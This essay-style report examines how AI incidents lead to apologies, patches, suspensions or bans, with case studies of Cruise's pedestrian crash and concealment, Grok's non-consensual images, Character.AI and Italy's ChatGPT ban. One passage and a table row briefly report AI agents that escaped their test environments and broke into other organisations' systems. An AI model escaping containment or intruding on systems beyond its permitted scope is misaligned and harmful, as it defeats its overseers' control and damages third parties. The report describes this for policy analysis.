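| End of a product or feature | 4.4% |

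The statements included apologies, justifications and flat denials, and in many cases no further public action followed. Withdrawal was the rarest response, with 47 cases. Companies carried out 39 of those, and regulators were involved in only about six.

These figures complicate the critics' case. Design changes appear in only about one incident in ten, even though the category includes ordinary repairs such as LinkedIn's revision of an algorithm to reduce gender bias. When companies did not withdraw a product, they were more likely to issue a statement than to announce a patch. They may have made many repairs silently, which a study based on press reports can't count.

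The repository also contains more high-profile cases than a random sample would. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human coders on 87% of the judgements about responses that the coders checked, but even a small error rate matters when counting rare events. If the model wrongly recorded a withdrawal in 2% of the incidents without one, about 20 of the 47 recorded withdrawals would be mistakes.

Major responses also take time. The data include Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI's maker, but they end before the company barred minors from open-ended chat and settled the suit. Xiao and colleagues describe the overall pattern as early and symbolic. That is a fair description of a press statement, but less so of a lawsuit that may lead to compensation two years later.

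Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined whether AI incidents are more likely to get a response when it is clear who is responsible. They analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database, whose editors had marked 48 of the incidents as having a response. In 45% of all incidents, one organisation had both built and deployed the system, so there was little doubt about whom to ask for a response. But these cases made up only 33% of incidents with a response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with a response.

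However, most of the anonymous cases involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people other than the wrongdoers. For example, after AI-made nude images of pupils reportedly circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, police investigated and politicians proposed new laws. Only five of the reports marked as responses were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and none explained what the company had learned.

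The gap could also be chance, since a third of 48 is only 16 incidents and 45% would have been about 22. The database relies on English-language media and a few prolific contributors. The safest conclusion is that identifying the responsible company is not enough to make it respond. Richards and colleagues suggest that companies respond more fully when a regulator has jurisdiction or the victim is an organisation. Microsoft responded to the scandal over its chatbot Tay with a blog post, but it opened an investigation within a month in a case where the company had harmed an organisation.

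### The Cruise crash

The case of Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), can show more clearly what leads to a heavy response. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023) allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. Cruise was already under scrutiny and had filed an *Equipment Recall Report* in April covering 300 of its driving systems. After an incident with a fire truck, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs.

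At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 miles an hour and stopped briefly. It then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and filed the results with the utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and not driven on. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a side collision, instead of making the emergency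 stop it would have made after a frontal one. An error in its map also kept it from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. Luu, who published notes on the investigation, points out that the software could otherwise have moved the car as far as 100 feet.

Cruise soon corrected this fault with a software update. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed on 2 November, covers 950 driverless systems and describes how the update would have kept the car still. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

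Collisions that are rare per mile become more frequent as a fleet grows. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 47.5 million miles annually. By Cruise's estimate, that would mean between one such collision every two years and almost five a year. When the crash happened, the company had driven a little over five million miles in total.

### How Cruise lost its permits

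The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, nine days before Cruise filed the recall. California DMV (2023) gave two reasons for the suspension. The car's second movement suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise had failed to mention that movement when it met officials the day after the crash. According to the order, the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency.

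Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. The boards of Cruise and GM's holding companies had the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigate. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It found that more than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. But a poor internet connection interrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise described what the officials had missed.

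Notes from a preparatory meeting that morning show that an employee called the car's movement the "biggest issue". After the DMV meeting, another wrote that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask", according to Luu's notes. Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but the chief executive and chief operating officer refused. Meanwhile, employees kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even though senior communications staff knew this was wrong.

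Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. It noted that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA the same day and showed it to city officials without trouble. But the firm worked for the companies it was investigating and did not interview the regulators. Cruise later accepted a harsher account when it admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

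Federal rules require a report within a day of a serious crash. Cruise's report was false because it left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and its ten-day update left this out too. Cruise had made a paralegal responsible for the update, and nobody told the paralegal to add the dragging.

No one can know whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise if the company had been candid. The danger from the car's behaviour was a separate ground for the suspension, and the DMV received the full video only on 13 October. But the DMV had less reason to trust Cruise's assurances about a fix once it believed Cruise had misled it. Waymo, which filed a recall over its cars' behaviour around school buses, kept its service running throughout.

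### Penalties and the end of the business

Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) $75,000. In a ruling, the CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full facts. Cruise eventually paid the higher sum, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum the commission could impose. NHTSA's *Consent Order* added $1.5 million in September 2024, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine that November. SFist (2024) reported that the injured woman received $8 million in a settlement and that state regulators had rejected calls for an independent investigation.

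The three public penalties came to about $2.1 million, or about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. It immediately ended the company's driverless service in San Francisco, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere else. Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff in December 2023, and 11 employees connected with the briefings left.

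In December 2024 GM stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business. Mathews (2024), in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*, reported that GM cited growing competition and the time and expense of expanding. GM expected to save $1 billion a year. By then Cruise was testing cars again in Houston and other cities, so the suspension did not directly end the company. The suspension probably made an expensive business harder to justify, though GM did not give that as a reason.

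The withdrawal also left NHTSA's questions unanswered. The agency had been investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general, well beyond the fault addressed by the recall. It closed the case in January 2025 because Cruise had filed the recall and no longer had cars on public roads, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Nobody found out how the patched software would have performed in driverless service. The consent order had required Cruise to report on its software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks every 90 days for two years. Few regulators have obtained such close supervision of a company's patches, but GM decided to close the driverless service within three months of the order.

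### Grok's images and Character.AI's young users

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted sexualised images of real women and some children in public replies. The victims had not consented and often had never used Grok.

X first limited image generation in those replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but did not change what it could do. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes, and both countries restored access within about three weeks of their bans. Britain brought into force a law, passed the year before, that made it an offence to create intimate images without consent, and the European Commission opened an investigation.

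Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the second half of January still obtained sexualised images, sometimes after telling it that the people shown had not consented. The blocks had therefore ended before anyone could be confident that the repair worked. The criminal offence, by contrast, applies whichever program someone uses and stays in force when a company releases an update.

Character.AI took longer to act, but it went further. In October 2025, a year after the first safety measures that followed Garcia's suit, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November and limit them to two hours a day until then. It said it was responding partly to questions from regulators.

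For those users this was a withdrawal, because it removed the activity that had made the app attractive. It came after 13 months of smaller measures. Critics can say those measures delayed a decision the company should have made at the start, while defenders can say the company tried lighter remedies first and moved on when they were not enough. The company has not published figures on how well the earlier measures worked, so outsiders cannot tell from the public record which view is right. The new rule also depends on age checks, and a teenager who passes for an adult regains access to the old product.

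### A ban lifted after repairs

Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, after a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people. OpenAI blocked Italian users. In April the authority listed the changes the company had to make, and the service returned on 28 April.

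By then OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training and a page on which users confirmed their age. The authority could check these changes by opening the website, but it could not so easily check whether the company had a right to its training data or whether the model would stop inventing facts about people. The service returned before anyone had settled those questions. The ban quickly produced fixes that a company could make in a month, but it had little effect on problems that came from how OpenAI had built the model.

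Even so, a conditional ban like this requires the company to satisfy the regulator before the product returns to use, whereas an ordinary patch leaves the product in use while the regulator tries to show that the repair failed. The banned company also loses customers with every day of delay. California used the same approach with Cruise. The suspension had no fixed length, and California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that the department had given Cruise the steps needed to apply for reinstatement.

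### What brings a heavy response

European regulators now face a similar choice over the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which could put tests of unreleased models outside the Commission's authority.

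| Case | Harm | Evidence outside the company | Company's candour | Power to stop the product | Heaviest response so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Severe injury to a pedestrian | City officials had seen the full video | Left the dragging out of briefings and reports | The state could suspend permits at once | Suspension, then closure by the owner |
| Grok | Sexualised images of real people | Anyone could see the images on X | Announced limits that testers later got round | Governments could block access | Temporary national bans |
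| Character.AI | Suicides that families linked to the app | Families had some of the conversations | Announced measures but settled before trial | No US agency had a clear power to suspend it | End of open-ended chat for minors |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Exposed data, but no physical injury | The data leak was public | Disclosed the leak | The data authority could order an immediate halt | About four weeks without the service |
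| Agent break-ins | Intrusions into real organisations' systems | Little beyond the companies' own disclosures | Published accounts of what happened | The Commission can restrict models, but lawyers dispute whether this covers tests | Inquiries |

The severity of the harm is a poor guide to what happened in these cases. Italy halted ChatGPT although nobody had been physically hurt, while Character.AI kept minors on its app for more than a year after Garcia sued over her son's death. The authorities' legal powers are a better guide, since the quickest prohibitions came from those that could act first and hear objections later. Cruise could demand a hearing, for example, but its suspension stayed in force while it waited. Five well-known cases can't prove a rule, though, and cases where regulators had this power but chose not to use it might show a very different pattern.

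Outside evidence also mattered, because the DMV might have learned of the dragging much later if city officials had not seen Cruise's full video. The agent break-ins are unusual because regulators know about them largely from the companies. If the Commission punishes Anthropic and OpenAI more heavily than companies that kept quiet, other laboratories will have a reason to search their records less carefully. The Commission could avoid this by treating concealment as a separate and more serious offence. US prosecutors did something similar when they counted Cruise's later cooperation in its favour.

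### When a ban costs safety

Opponents of prohibition argue that it can cause more harm than it prevents, because people may switch to a more dangerous alternative. Suppose a driverless fleet would injure five pedestrians in a year, including those hurt by a known fault, and human drivers covering the same miles would injure ten. Suspending the fleet for a year would lead to five more injuries. If the fleet would injure 15 instead, suspending it would prevent five injuries.

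A regulator can do this calculation only with honest records. Cruise described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. NHTSA later counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving, but nobody can work out a rate from NHTSA's figure without the mileage behind it. A company that conceals a crash therefore weakens its best argument against a ban, because the regulator can no longer rely on the figures that might show its product is safer than the alternative.

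The argument is also stronger against a long ban than a short one. Once a company has a working repair, the fair comparison is between the repaired product and whatever people would use in its place. Keeping Cruise's cars off the road for weeks while engineers tested the new software might have prevented another dragging and done little harm. But if the software worked and the cars were otherwise safer than human drivers, a ban lasting years would have caused more injuries than it prevented.

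Bans on software can also be easy to evade. People in a country that blocks a chatbot can often reach it through a VPN, and they can run a model with published weights on their own computers. Some will move to a less careful provider. A teenager who loses a companion on Character.AI may find another on an app with no safeguards. Applying the same rule to every provider would reduce this switching, as it would with Meta's time limits.

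Regulators can reduce the drawbacks of a ban by narrowing it. California stopped Cruise from running driverless cars but let it keep its permit to test with a safety driver. The company could install its repair, log test miles and look for further faults with a person ready to brake.
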